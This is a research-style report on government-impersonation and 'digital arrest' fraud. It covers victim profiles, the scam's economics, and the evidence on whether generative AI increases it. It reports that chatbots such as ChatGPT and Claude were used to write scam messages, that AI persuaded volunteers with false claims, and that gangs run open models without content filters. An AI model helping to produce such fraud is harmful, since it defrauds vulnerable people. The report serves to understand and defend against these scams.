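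Americans made more than a million reports of imposter scams of all kinds in 2025 (FTC, 2026). *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026) notes that most reported imposter scams ended without any loss. Reports of government impersonation rose by 40% that year, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, but reported losses to government impersonators rose by only 17%. Toll texts reach many people and ask each for a small amount, so they can raise the number of reports without adding much to the losses.

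India receives about 33,000 complaints of digital arrest a year, or roughly one for every 44,000 people. Even if only one victim in ten complains, about one Indian in 4,400 falls victim each year. That is far below the success rates in the American experiments, mainly because most people never get such a call or end it early. Nobody knows what share of the calls succeed, because nobody knows how many the gangs make.

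### Are the victims mostly old?

In 2024, people in the United States aged 18 to 59 were more likely than older people to report losing money to fraud (Fletcher, 2025, *FTC Data Insights*). That comparison covers all types of fraud, and younger adults were especially likely to report losses to online shopping, job and investment scams.

Chinese evidence is consistent with this. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, interviewed 71 people in Chongqing who had registered with the police as victims of telecom fraud. Their average age was 34, and only three said they were retired, though 27 gave no occupation. The researchers also surveyed a university and confirmed 409 students as victims. Impersonation was the most common method, with 135 cases, but this category can include fake customer-service staff as well as fake police.

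Nearly three-quarters of those students had not told the police. Of the 297 who did not report, 162 said the loss was small and only seven said they were embarrassed. If young people lose small sums and don't report them, police records will make fraud victims look older than they are. But both Chinese samples came from groups that were easy to reach, so neither can show how risk changes with age.

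Indian sources disagree about who is most affected. NITI Aayog's *Digital Arrest The Modern Day Cyber Scam* (2025) lists young people, the elderly and rural residents as frequent targets, groups that together make up much of the population. A psychology paper, *Digital arrest in the cyber age*, describes the victims as mainly retired people and senior citizens, but it relies on newspaper reports, and newspapers tend to choose cases with large losses. Some victims are younger. In 2025, callers kept a 41-year-old businessman in Kolkata under digital arrest for 12 days and took ₹75.5 lakh (about $84,000), according to ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors.

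People over 60 make up only about a tenth of India's population, so they could be a minority of victims and still face a higher risk per person. Settling this would require the ages of everyone who complained, including those whose cases were never reported in a newspaper.

### Education and loneliness

Education gives less protection than people expect. In the Rush experiment, those who went along had slightly more schooling than those who raised doubts. University staff also gave their digits to the fake employer.

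Education may still make a difference. Both experiments included few people with little schooling, and in India such people tend to have less money for fraudsters to take. Specific knowledge seems to help, since the doubters had higher financial literacy and scam awareness. Huang and colleagues found that defrauded students scored higher than others on a gullibility questionnaire and lower on one about seeking the truth. But the students answered after the fraud, and being cheated may change how people describe themselves.

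Evidence on loneliness is mixed. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024, *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*) surveyed 934 Americans whom law enforcement had identified as victims of mass-marketing scams, and compared their answers with incidents postal inspectors had observed. Lonelier victims reported more frauds, but the inspectors had not observed more against them. The inspectors had observed more incidents against victims who took part in fewer social activities, though these victims did not report more.

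These results suggest that researchers should distinguish feeling lonely from having little contact with other people, and distinguish being defrauded from remembering and admitting it. DeLiema and colleagues compared victims only with other victims, so they can show who is defrauded repeatedly but not who becomes a victim in the first place.

Isolation may matter more after the first call. Someone can give a stranger four digits in a minute even with family in the next room, but a caller can keep control for two weeks only if nobody interrupts. A friend ended Shweta Arya's digital arrest on the eighth day. But callers in Ambala and Faridabad frightened both members of a couple, so living with someone is not enough protection.

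### Who loses the most money

Age matters most for large losses. The FTC calculated that in 2024, after adjusting for the size of each age group, Americans aged 60 and over were more than twice as likely as younger adults to report losing $10,000 or more to business or government impersonators. They were three times as likely to report losing over $100,000.

The typical loss also rises with age, but it is much smaller. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, the median reported loss to all fraud in 2024 was $1,000 for people in their seventies and about $417 for those in their twenties. A year earlier, the FTC found a median of $1,450 for people aged 80 and over.

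A small number of victims account for most of the money lost. In 2025, 6,769 older Americans reported losing $100,000 or more to fraud, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). They were 6% of older victims but suffered 70% of the age group's $3 billion in losses, an average of about $310,000 each. Most reported losses were under $1,000, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026). These figures cover every kind of fraud, and investment scams cost older Americans the most.

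Wealth explains much of this pattern. Baby boomers, now aged 62 to 80, hold about 51% of American wealth and millennials about 11% (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*). A fraudster who deceives 75-year-olds and 30-year-olds equally often will usually take more from the 75-year-olds. Large losses among older people are therefore poor evidence that they are easier to deceive.

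Impersonation fraud can also cause very large losses, because a victim persuaded to move savings to a "safe" account may move everything, whereas a buyer of a fake product loses only its price. An Indian victim whom The Quint calls Sushma had nearly ₹6 crore (about $670,000) and was left with ₹10 lakh, less than 2% of it.

### From one short call to weeks of obedience

The two experiments tested whether people would disclose information in one short call. Neither team threatened anyone with prison, watched anyone on video or ordered anyone to keep a secret, and an ethics board would probably not approve an experiment that did.

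The success rates from the experiments therefore can't be converted into a rate for digital arrest. The pressure in a real case would make more people comply, but the demand is also much larger, and many people who would give a stranger four digits would refuse to hand over their savings. It is not known how many people drop out between the first call and the first payment.

Recent research in India has not filled this gap. Two psychology papers, *Digital arrest in the cyber age* and *Digital Arrest in India*, offer concepts and theories but do not draw on interviews with victims. The first describes digital arrest as a short, high-pressure crime, in contrast to romance fraud, but callers controlled some victims for three months.

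The Chongqing interviews come closer to describing how one payment leads to another. Some victims told Huang and colleagues that they kept complying after contradictions began to appear. Others expected their money back, were told that a new problem required another transfer, and paid again to recover what they had already sent. Most accounts of these repeat payments involved loans or paid online tasks, but digital-arrest victims also expect their money back.

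The woman in Gujarat who lost ₹19.24 crore sent money to more than 30 bank accounts, according to BasisPoint Insight's *The Anatomy of a Digital Arrest Scam*. She must have made at least as many payments, and she could have stopped before any of them. An experiment that ends after one request cannot show why someone keeps paying.

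## What could generative AI change in this kind of fraud?

What a gang earns by impersonating officials depends on how many people it calls and how many of them drop out at each stage:

money taken = people called × share who answer × share who believe × share who pay × average payment

The gang's callers have time for a limited number of conversations, and its mule accounts can receive only so much money before someone blocks them. Generative AI could raise several terms in the formula, but whether losses would then grow depends on how close the gang already is to these two limits.

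### A worked example

Suppose a gang calls 10,000 people in a month. Only three of the values below come from data, and the rest are assumptions that show how the parts fit together.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People called in a month | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Share who answer | 29% | 186 of 644 older Americans |
| Share of those who believe | 51% | 94 of the 186 |
| Share of believers who pay | 1% | Assumed |
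| Average payment | ₹3 lakh | Assumed, close to India's average reported loss per complaint in 2026 |
| Time on each answered call | 5 minutes | Assumed |
| Further time on each believer | 1 hour | Assumed |
| Further time on each person who pays | 40 hours | Assumed |
| Hours each caller works in a month | 200 | Assumed |
| Mule accounts available in a month | 5 | Assumed |
| Victims per account | 3.6 | 238 victims and 67 accounts in the CBI's case; that this is the most an account can take is assumed |

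The 29% and the 51% come from the Rush experiment with a made-up agency, so a real gang's shares could be higher or lower.

Of the 10,000 people, 2,900 answer, about 1,480 believe the caller, and 15 pay a total of ₹45 lakh (about $50,000). The calls take about 2,320 hours, the work of 12 people, and the payments fill a little over four of the five accounts.

Now suppose that AI lets the same staff call twice as many people. Thirty people are willing to pay, but the accounts can take money from only 18 of them, so the gang's takings rise by only a fifth, to ₹54 lakh.

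This result depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of the people who believe the call pay. If only 0.1% pay, the gang robs one or two people a month and most of its accounts go unused. Doubling the calls would then double the takings, and the gang could make about twelve times as many calls before it ran out of accounts. Nobody has published the real share, so we can't tell which case is closer to real gangs.

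The terms in the formula also differ in how much they can grow. If 29% of people answer, that share can rise at most about three and a half times, and belief can at most double from 51%. The share who pay could in principle rise a hundredfold. A better caller could therefore gain most by persuading believers to pay, which is also the stage researchers know least about.

### Being understood and being believed

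AI can do little about whether people pick up the phone, because they decide before they hear a voice, but it might affect whether they stay on the line. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports on a survey in which an AI interviewer called 104 adults over three days. Seventy picked up at least once, 29 of those hung up during the introduction, and 30 finished the survey. They had no reason to fear hanging up, whereas a scammer posing as an official threatens people with arrest if they do.

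Language matters more for reach, because a gang in Cambodia that wants to rob people in India or Japan needs callers who speak the right languages well. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence of how compounds use AI to work across languages. It draws on interviews between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders, mostly trafficking survivors who had done low-level work, along with some managers, money launderers and AI specialists. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that AI was part of their daily work. Workers used chatbots to translate and polish messages and draft replies, which let them write to targets in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Swapping faces in short video calls was also routine.

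These insiders worked in romance-baiting, a fraud in which workers befriend or court people by text for weeks and then steer them into fake investments. The researchers found many of them through charities and survivor networks, so the 34 do not represent every compound. Translated text is also less useful in a digital arrest, where the fake officer has to reply immediately by voice. His accent should also fit the place he claims to be calling from, such as Mumbai. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a caller's accent affects who falls for telephone scams. Synthetic speech could supply a fitting accent, but it is not known how many people now hang up because the accent is wrong.

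Image models can remove errors from forged documents, such as the wrong stamp on the fake warrant used against S. P. Oswal. This would help scammers deceive only people who notice such errors, and Oswal paid despite the error.

Many victims cannot tell a synthetic voice from a human one either. Bhatti's team played 16 short clips from scam calls, including false tax demands, to 22 Americans. Two men and two synthetic voices read the same scripts in both a calm and an urgent tone. Listeners labelled 37.5% of the clips correctly, but this score counts every "unsure" answer as a mistake, so it doesn't show that they did worse than guessing. A separate analysis, which corrected for any bias towards one answer, found they had almost no ability to tell the voices apart. Listeners tended to mistake six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human clips for synthetic. The nine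 who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes did about as badly as the rest.

With 22 listeners and four voices, this experiment is too small to give a reliable error rate. Larger studies found that people did somewhat better than chance. In 2023 a team led by Kimberly Mai reported that listeners caught 73% of synthetic clips in English and Mandarin. A meta-analysis cited in *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) put people's accuracy with deepfakes of all kinds at about 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

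Bhatti's experiment used generic voices. In a 2025 study of voice clones, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported that people judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a synthetic voice as synthetic only about 60% of the time.

A clone is most useful when the victim knows the person being imitated. In January 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong joined a video conference with what seemed to be several colleagues, including the company's finance chief, and then transferred about HK$200 million ($25.6 million). According to Ashraf, the conference consisted of pre-recorded deepfakes. A fake policeman rarely needs to look or sound like a specific person, but a good likeness of the Chief Justice might have made Oswal's staged hearing even more convincing.

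A victim who is sure that the caller is human still doesn't know whether the caller is a police officer. Sounding artificial could matter more, since anyone who realises that the "inspector" is software has a strong reason to hang up. Synthetic voices that pass as human would let a gang replace its callers without losing victims, which is different from fooling people who would otherwise have seen through the fraud.

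Personal detail may do more to make a caller believable, as the false employer's success at Arizona State University suggests. A language model could quickly turn leaked records of victims' addresses, banks and recent parcels into plausible accusations, for thousands of people at a time. A gang whose callers already read from the same records would benefit less.

### Persuading people to act

In the second part of their research, Gressel's team tested whether AI could win people's trust and then get them to comply with a request. The team told 22 volunteers that they would text with two people for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was an AI agent posing as a human, and the other was a university staff member with six hours of training in the fraudsters' methods. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

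Compliance was 46% with the AI partner and 18% with the human. That is ten people compared with four, so the gap would have disappeared if three fewer people had complied with the AI and three more with the human. The partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, and some volunteers may have preferred one of them. However, the volunteers reported more trust in the AI on the researchers' scales and sent it most of their messages.

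Ashraf treats this result as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators. But the human partners were not fraudsters, and Gressel and colleagues point out that real fraudsters have months of practice and strong reasons to succeed. The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking, so the study can't show how many targets an AI agent would lose in the first minutes.

Much larger experiments support the general finding that AI can persuade people in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. In the first three of four experiments, AI models and human persuaders tried to change people's minds about British policies. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than competitive debaters, including four world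 champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. It moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

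Much of the AI's advantage over the debaters would probably disappear in a phone scam. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. They concluded that its advantage came from the number of factual claims it could make. On the phone, a synthetic voice can't usefully talk faster than a person can follow. The advantage could survive in written messages, where a gang could send a worried victim long case summaries and legal explanations within seconds of each question.

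The inaccurate claims persuaded listeners about as well as the accurate ones, and how strongly listeners suspected a partner of making things up had almost no relation to how much of what the partner said was false. Oswal's callers threatened him with a law that does not exist. An AI could keep inventing such laws and answer questions about them without hesitating.

When the researchers contacted people again, mostly about ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would limit a political campaign more than a fraud, because the victim of a digital arrest has to believe the callers for only days or weeks, and the callers keep talking throughout.

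Smaller studies found similar effects in speech and shopping. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people talked aloud with an AI that answered in a synthetic voice, and they changed their views more than people in control conversations did. They could also read a transcript, and each conversation lasted only four turns. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 247 of 404 people chose a sponsored book when an AI chat steered them towards one, against 90 of 402 in the comparison condition.

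None of these experiments involved threats. The evidence closest to a threat comes from debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied overdue loans from 2021 and 2022 at a Chinese lender that used both AI and human callers. The AI callers warned borrowers about late fees, damaged credit records and possible calls to their relatives. Some of the loans went to AI or human callers at random, which allowed a fair comparison.

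The AI callers did much worse than human callers. On the first answered call, the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and the share who paid the same day was 18 points lower. Borrowers also broke promises to the AI more often. They were no more likely to hang up on it in the first ten seconds, but their conversations with it were 31 seconds shorter on average. In a separate comparison of small loans, the share of the overdue amount collected after a month was nine points lower for the AI than for humans.

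This system followed a script and had a voice that people easily recognised as synthetic, so it is a poor guide to what current AI can do. Being human might still matter, because breaking a promise to a person is embarrassing and, Choi and colleagues suggest, people feel less obliged to a machine. They also cite a 2019 study in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as skilled human staff did. Disclosing at the start of the call that the caller was an AI cut sales by about 80%. If recognition explains most of the gap between AI and human callers in debt collection, a voice that passes as human could close most of it.

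Together, the experiments make it likely that AI can raise the share of people who comply with small requests in text. They are weaker evidence about large payments under threat, because a victim who is asked for ₹50 lakh has far more reason to resist than someone deciding what to do with £1. The experiments tested models from 2026 or earlier, including some from 2024, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

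### Replacing the people who make the calls

AI could change the economics of the fraud by doing the talking, even if it is no more persuasive than a human. Gressel's team mapped one romance-baiting division in Myanmar with about 300 staff and found that 87% worked on finding targets and building trust, almost all of it through scripted conversation. The other 13% managed the division, took the money, laundered it and ran the technology.

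If AI did all the conversational work, the remaining 39 people would support the same output that 300 did before, so output per worker would be about 7.7 times as high (300 ÷ 39). If AI did only a share *s* of that work, output per worker would be multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87*s*), which is 1.8 when half is automated and 4.6 when nine-tenths is. The last part to be automated raises output per worker the most, because each job removed is then a larger share of the remaining staff.

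The figure of 7.7 is an upper limit because it assumes that AI holds every conversation as well as a person and needs no supervision. The 87% is also based on staff in one division that ran a different fraud, romance-baiting, in which junior workers build trust and then hand the victim to senior staff for the theft. Insiders consistently said that gangs would not leave this final stage to software, because one mistake could waste weeks of preparation. In a digital arrest, the threats, surveillance and demands for money happen at the same time, so a gang with the same caution would keep humans on a larger part of the work.

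In the worked example, the 15 people who pay take up about a quarter of the callers' hours. If AI handled everyone else and humans took over only with those 15, the same callers could deal with nearly four times as many paying victims. This assumes the AI can tell in advance who will pay, which no gang can do perfectly.

By 2024, AI could already run a scam call without a human operator. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) had an AI system telephone 240 volunteers who were playing employees of an invented company. It got sensitive information from 52% of them overall, from 77% of those given no warning and from 33% of those given the strongest warning. About two-thirds of the volunteers found the conversation realistic.

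Volunteers in a role-play lose nothing by giving away invented secrets, so these rates can't be applied to the public, as Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge. The study also had no human callers for comparison. It did establish that software could already hold the whole conversation, at $0.50 to $1.16 per success.

These costs seem hard to reconcile with what insiders told Gressel's team, which was that cost was the main barrier to full automation because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. But an office call lasts minutes, while romance-baiting takes weeks of messages. A digital arrest would also be expensive to automate, since it may need days of live speech and video. Falling AI prices would weaken this barrier, and so would police raids, which make it more expensive to keep hundreds of people in one building. Some compounds had automated some first messages and begun trials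 in which one worker used AI to chat with several victims at once. As of 2025, the researchers had no reports of a fraud that AI ran from start to finish.

AI companies' safeguards may hinder AI-written threats more than AI-written romance scams. Gressel and colleagues had a model write 250 conversations for each of several frauds and ran three content filters on them. Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, which used urgent and threatening language, but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and it flagged those for the wrong reasons. The other two filters, which look mainly for abusive language, missed every tax scam. A good filter can therefore recognise a fake official's threats, but it helps only if the company providing the AI uses it. Gangs that run openly published models on their own computers can leave the filter out.

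### Receiving the money

Generative AI helps least with collecting the money once the victim agrees to pay. It could write the loan and job offers that attract people whose bank accounts the gang can use, and forged identity papers might get some accounts past a bank's checks. But the gang still needs someone to open or hand over each account, and must replace any account a bank closes.

If the gang in the example achieved the full 7.7-fold increase, it would persuade about 115 victims a month to pay and would need 32 accounts to receive the money. With five accounts, it could rob only 18 people a month. The number of people robbed would rise 7.7 times only if the supply of accounts, and of people to empty them, grew as fast.

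Generative AI could loosen this limit indirectly by making conversations with victims cheaper. Banks often learn that an account belongs to a gang when a victim complains, and victims do not complain while they believe they are under arrest. If watching a victim cost almost nothing, a gang could keep more victims quiet for longer and use each account for more payments before anyone reported it.

A gang with more willing victims than its accounts can handle could also choose the richest. In the example, doubling the calls produces 30 people who would pay ₹90 lakh in total, but the accounts have room for only 18 of them. If the 12 poorest would have paid ₹1 lakh each, the gang could turn them away and collect ₹78 lakh from the other 18. That is 73% more money than before, from only a fifth more victims. Callers already ask victims to list their assets, so they often know who is richest. A limit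 on the amount each account can receive would prevent this gain, but a limit on the number of victims would not.

Mule accounts also matter less where victims pay in other ways. Many older Americans pay impersonators in cryptocurrency, which can go straight to the gang. The supply of accounts limits these scams less, so cheaper or more persuasive callers could increase losses more than they would in India. Couriers who collect cash or gold are a stricter limit, because each can visit only so many houses in a day.

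Generative AI doesn't give a caller control over the victim's bank. It could coach a victim on what to tell a bank clerk, as human callers already do, but it can't raise the victim's daily transfer limit or shorten a debit hold. The longer a payment is delayed, the more time there is for a relative to call the victim.

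## Has generative AI increased these frauds so far?

In 2025 the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, received 32,424 complaints of government impersonation, and 260 of them (0.8%) mentioned AI. Those 260 accounted for $7.1 million of the $798 million in reported losses (0.9%). The AI shares were larger for most other kinds of fraud. These figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the first to count mentions of AI.

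| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | 260 of 32,424 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Technical and customer support | 574 of 47,794 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 of 24,768 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence | 626 of 23,159 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 of 24,688 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Investment | 4,356 of 72,984 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
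| All complaints | 22,364 of 1,008,597 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

Impersonation victims who mentioned AI lost slightly more on average, about $27,200 against $24,600 for the rest. Only 260 complaints mentioned AI, so a single loss of $700,000 would account for the whole gap.

### What the tally can show

IC3 labels a complaint "AI Related" when the information in it refers to AI, without requiring proof that the criminals used it. Someone who noticed a flat voice or a delay on the line may have guessed that AI was involved. Investment fraudsters also often advertise AI trading programs that do not exist, and a complaint describing such an advertisement refers to AI even if the fraudsters used none. This may explain part of investment fraud's high share.

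For false officials, victims' failure to report AI use probably matters more than mistaken reports of it. In experiments, many listeners took synthetic voices for human ones, and a victim who does that has no reason to mention AI in a report. Victims also can't tell when a gang has used a chatbot to translate its script or draft a forged warrant, because they see only the finished product. The tally therefore covers mainly cases in which a face or voice struck somebody as odd.

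The true share of complaints involving AI depends on how often victims of AI-assisted fraud mention it. If one in ten does, the 260 complaints that mention AI represent 2,600 cases, or 8% of the total. If one in fifty does, they represent 13,000, or 40%. Nobody has measured this rate, so the count alone can't rule out widespread use.

Complaints from older victims add to the uncertainty. Across all crimes, complainants aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Gangs may use AI less against older people, or older people may be worse at spotting it. If they are worse at it, the tally would undercount AI use most in the age group that lost 52% of the money taken by government impersonators.

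The FBI believes that victims under-report AI, but its argument is weak. It points out that losses in investment complaints mentioning AI came to $632 million while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters had not used AI.

IC3 also counts some police impersonation as romance and confidence fraud, because that category includes "distress" scams, in which callers imitate a relative in trouble and sometimes also pose as police officers. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams in 2025. Even if all of those scams had involved a false official, AI's share of impersonation losses would rise only to about 1.5%.

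### Complaints rose in the US and fell in India

If AI were driving these frauds, losses should have grown as the tools improved, and in the United States they did. In 2024, government-impersonation complaints to IC3 rose 22% and losses rose only 3%. In 2025, complaints rose 87% and losses rose 97%.

The increase has continued. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), a September public notice, reports nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses between January 2025 and July 2026. Subtracting the 2025 totals leaves about 28,500 complaints and $800 million in losses for the first seven months of 2026. Complaints therefore rose to about 4,100 a month, from 2,700 in 2025, and monthly losses rose by about 70%. The comparison assumes that the notice and the annual report use the same category.

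Indian complaints of digital arrest more than halved in 2025, and losses appear to have fallen 37% from 2024. The loss estimate is based on *What is Digital Arrest Scam. How to Identify and Report it*, a guide from the investment platform Kuvera, which gives totals of 297,727 complaints and ₹4,057.7 crore in losses from 2022 to May 2026. Subtracting the published figures for the other years leaves a loss of about ₹1,211 crore ($135 million) for 2025, which is between newspapers' conflicting estimates. The same method gives 58,239 complaints for 2025, exactly the number the government gave the Supreme Court.

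Gangs that target Americans and gangs that target Indians can buy the same AI tools, so something other than AI must explain at least the difference between the two countries. India's SIM-card blocks, awareness campaigns and any changes in counting may be part of the explanation, and complaints there might have fallen even further if the gangs had not had AI. In the US, victims may just have become more likely to report to IC3, since the FTC's count of losses grew far more slowly.

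Longer American trends don't match the spread of generative AI very well either. According to the FTC (2026), reported losses to imposter scams of all kinds nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025. But among older Americans, reports of losing $10,000 or more to business or government impersonators nearly doubled from 2020 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. These reports grew by 17% from 2023 to 2024, when voice cloning was cheap and chatbots were widely used.

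Government-impersonation complaints rose by 15,057 in 2025. The 260 complaints that mentioned AI equal 1.7% of that rise, and their losses equal 1.8% of the rise in losses. If AI had caused half of the extra complaints, about 7,500 people would have complained because of it, and at most one in 29 of them would have mentioned it. That would be possible if the gangs used AI mostly for writing and translation, where victims were unlikely to notice it.

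Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) attributes the surge in complaints to a wider wave of impersonation "fueled by" AI voice and messaging tools. The only evidence it offers that AI caused the rise is a figure of 260 complaints.

### Documented uses

The evidence for particular uses of AI varies widely in quality. Below, a claim that AI was used counts as confirmed if an investigating agency has stated it as its own finding, as alleged if it comes from a victim, an anonymous official or an open investigation, and as speculation otherwise.

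**The use of AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials is confirmed.** In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the name of senior US officials since April. Its December update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), dated the activity back to at least 2023. The senders had posed as White House, Cabinet and state officials and as members of Congress, and had messaged officials and their relatives and acquaintances.

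The impersonators usually began with a topic the target knew well and moved quickly to an encrypted messaging app. Some offered a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board. They then asked for a login code, a copy of a passport, an introduction to someone else or a wire transfer abroad. The FBI did not publish the number of targets or the amount of money lost.

These targets are the people most likely to know how the official sounds, so a voice clone is worth making. But this form of authority-impersonation fraud is quite unlike digital arrest, because it depends on flattery and access, with no threat of arrest.

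Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025) describes a State Department cable alleging that someone used AI to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. Officials discussed the cable anonymously, and one called the attempts unsuccessful and not very sophisticated.

The clearest known case in which a likely clone of a public official's voice helped criminals take a large sum occurred in Italy in February 2025. Callers posing as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff asked some of the country's richest business people to help pay a ransom for kidnapped journalists, promising that the Bank of Italy would repay them. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of Inter Milan, transferred nearly €1 million, which the police later traced to a Dutch account and froze.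 Crosetto reported the fraud himself. The theft is confirmed, but the claim that AI produced his voice comes from the targets and from press accounts of the investigation.

Impersonation of an official on live video has been confirmed, though in a case that involved no theft. In September 2024 the US senator Ben Cardin joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had until recently been Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin ended the call when the questions became strange, and the Senate's security staff warned other offices. Whoever arranged the call seems to have wanted political statements. By 2024, then, an impostor could hold a live conversation using a synthetic face that would fool, for a while, someone who had met the real person.

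The FBI said in a September 2026 notice that AI lets scammers appear as law-enforcement and government officials on video calls. In a July 2026 notice, it also described generated video in live chats with supposed police. Neither notice includes a case, a count or a loss figure, so they establish that this happens in the US but not how often.

The July notice also describes a scheme that used AI-generated videos of a senior FBI leader. In the videos, which scammers circulated on social media, the leader appeared to urge people to file complaints on a website that was a copy of IC3's. The false form asked for a name, phone number, email address, the type of scam and the amount lost. These answers give the scammers a list of people who have already paid a fraudster and how much each one paid.

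**Face-swapping in scam compounds is confirmed for romance fraud.** Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers routinely swapped faces on short video calls, but these workers ran romance-baiting scams. Hong Kong police described the same technique in October 2024, when they arrested 27 people over a romance and investment fraud that had taken more than $46 million. In a digital arrest, face-swapping would mainly protect the caller from identification.

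Two frauds in India allegedly used generative AI. In November 2023 a 76-year-old man in Ghaziabad, near Delhi, paid blackmailers about ₹74,000 after a video call from someone who appeared to be Prem Prakash, a retired senior police officer. The man's family and the press called the video a deepfake. In 2024 a businessman in Mumbai paid ₹80,000 to a caller who claimed to be from the Indian embassy in Dubai and played him what sounded like his son crying in custody. Both sums are small compared with the losses in digital arrests, and both accounts rely on the victims' impressions. No forensic findings about either recording appear to be public.

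Claims that AI produced the forged warrants and court orders in Indian cases are speculation so far. A language or image model could have made them, but so could anyone with a scanner and ordinary editing software. An actor in a judge's robe would also have been enough to stage the fake hearing that S. P. Oswal described, though people could easily take it for a deepfake.

### Official warnings and company reports

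International bodies make stronger claims about AI's contribution than the American complaint data support. Interpol's March 2024 assessment of financial fraud warned that AI lets criminals run sophisticated campaigns cheaply and without advanced skills. Europol, the European Union's police agency, made AI a central theme of its 2025 assessment of organised crime and expected it to increase the scale of online fraud and make it harder to detect. Both organisations see a lot of casework, but they were describing a trend and did not publish an estimate of how much AI had added to fraud losses.

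In October 2024, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reported that mentions of deepfake products aimed at criminals had risen by more than 600% in the Telegram channels and underground markets it followed. The figure counts talk and advertising among criminals, and sellers advertise whether or not anybody buys. A market that barely existed a year earlier can also grow sevenfold and still be tiny.

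The *International AI Safety Report* is written by a large group of researchers with the backing of some 30 governments. Its February 2026 edition describes criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but says there is still little systematic data on how common or serious it is.

Security companies publish the most dramatic figures, and they sell protection against the threat they are measuring. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, reported that deepfakes in the Asia-Pacific region rose 1,530% from 2022 to 2023. The rise started from a very low base, and the figure covers attempts to get past identity checks, so it is more relevant to how mule accounts are opened than to phone calls.

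Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, reported in January 2026 that scams with payments to sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. But the gangs behind them differ in much more than their use of AI. Bigger and richer gangs can more easily afford AI tools, and would probably have taken more money even without AI. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing similar gangs, or the same gang before and after it started using the tools.

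AI companies can see some of this use directly. OpenAI's 2025 misuse reports describe accounts, many of them apparently linked to Cambodia or Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to translate messages and write to targets in investment and job scams. In February 2026 it also described accounts that posed as lawyers and US law enforcement in messages to people who had already been defrauded, the same kind of target as in the FBI's July notice. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 users a month used its model Claude to help write messages for romance scams.

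These reports confirm that fraud gangs use commercial chatbots. They can't show how much gangs use AI overall, because each company sees only its own users and a gang can run an openly published model without any company monitoring it. OpenAI said in October 2025 that criminals were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster. It also estimated that people use ChatGPT to check whether something is a scam up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud. If that is right, chatbots may also prevent some thefts, and an estimate of AI's net effect would have to subtract them.

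### The case that people already suffice

Digital arrest works without AI. Chinese-speaking gangs were running the same fraud by telephone twenty years ago. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, the FBI warned Americans about callers who posed as officers, using spoofed numbers and fake credentials, and who threatened people and told them to keep the call secret. The September 2026 notice updates that warning, and most of the methods in it would have been familiar in 2022.

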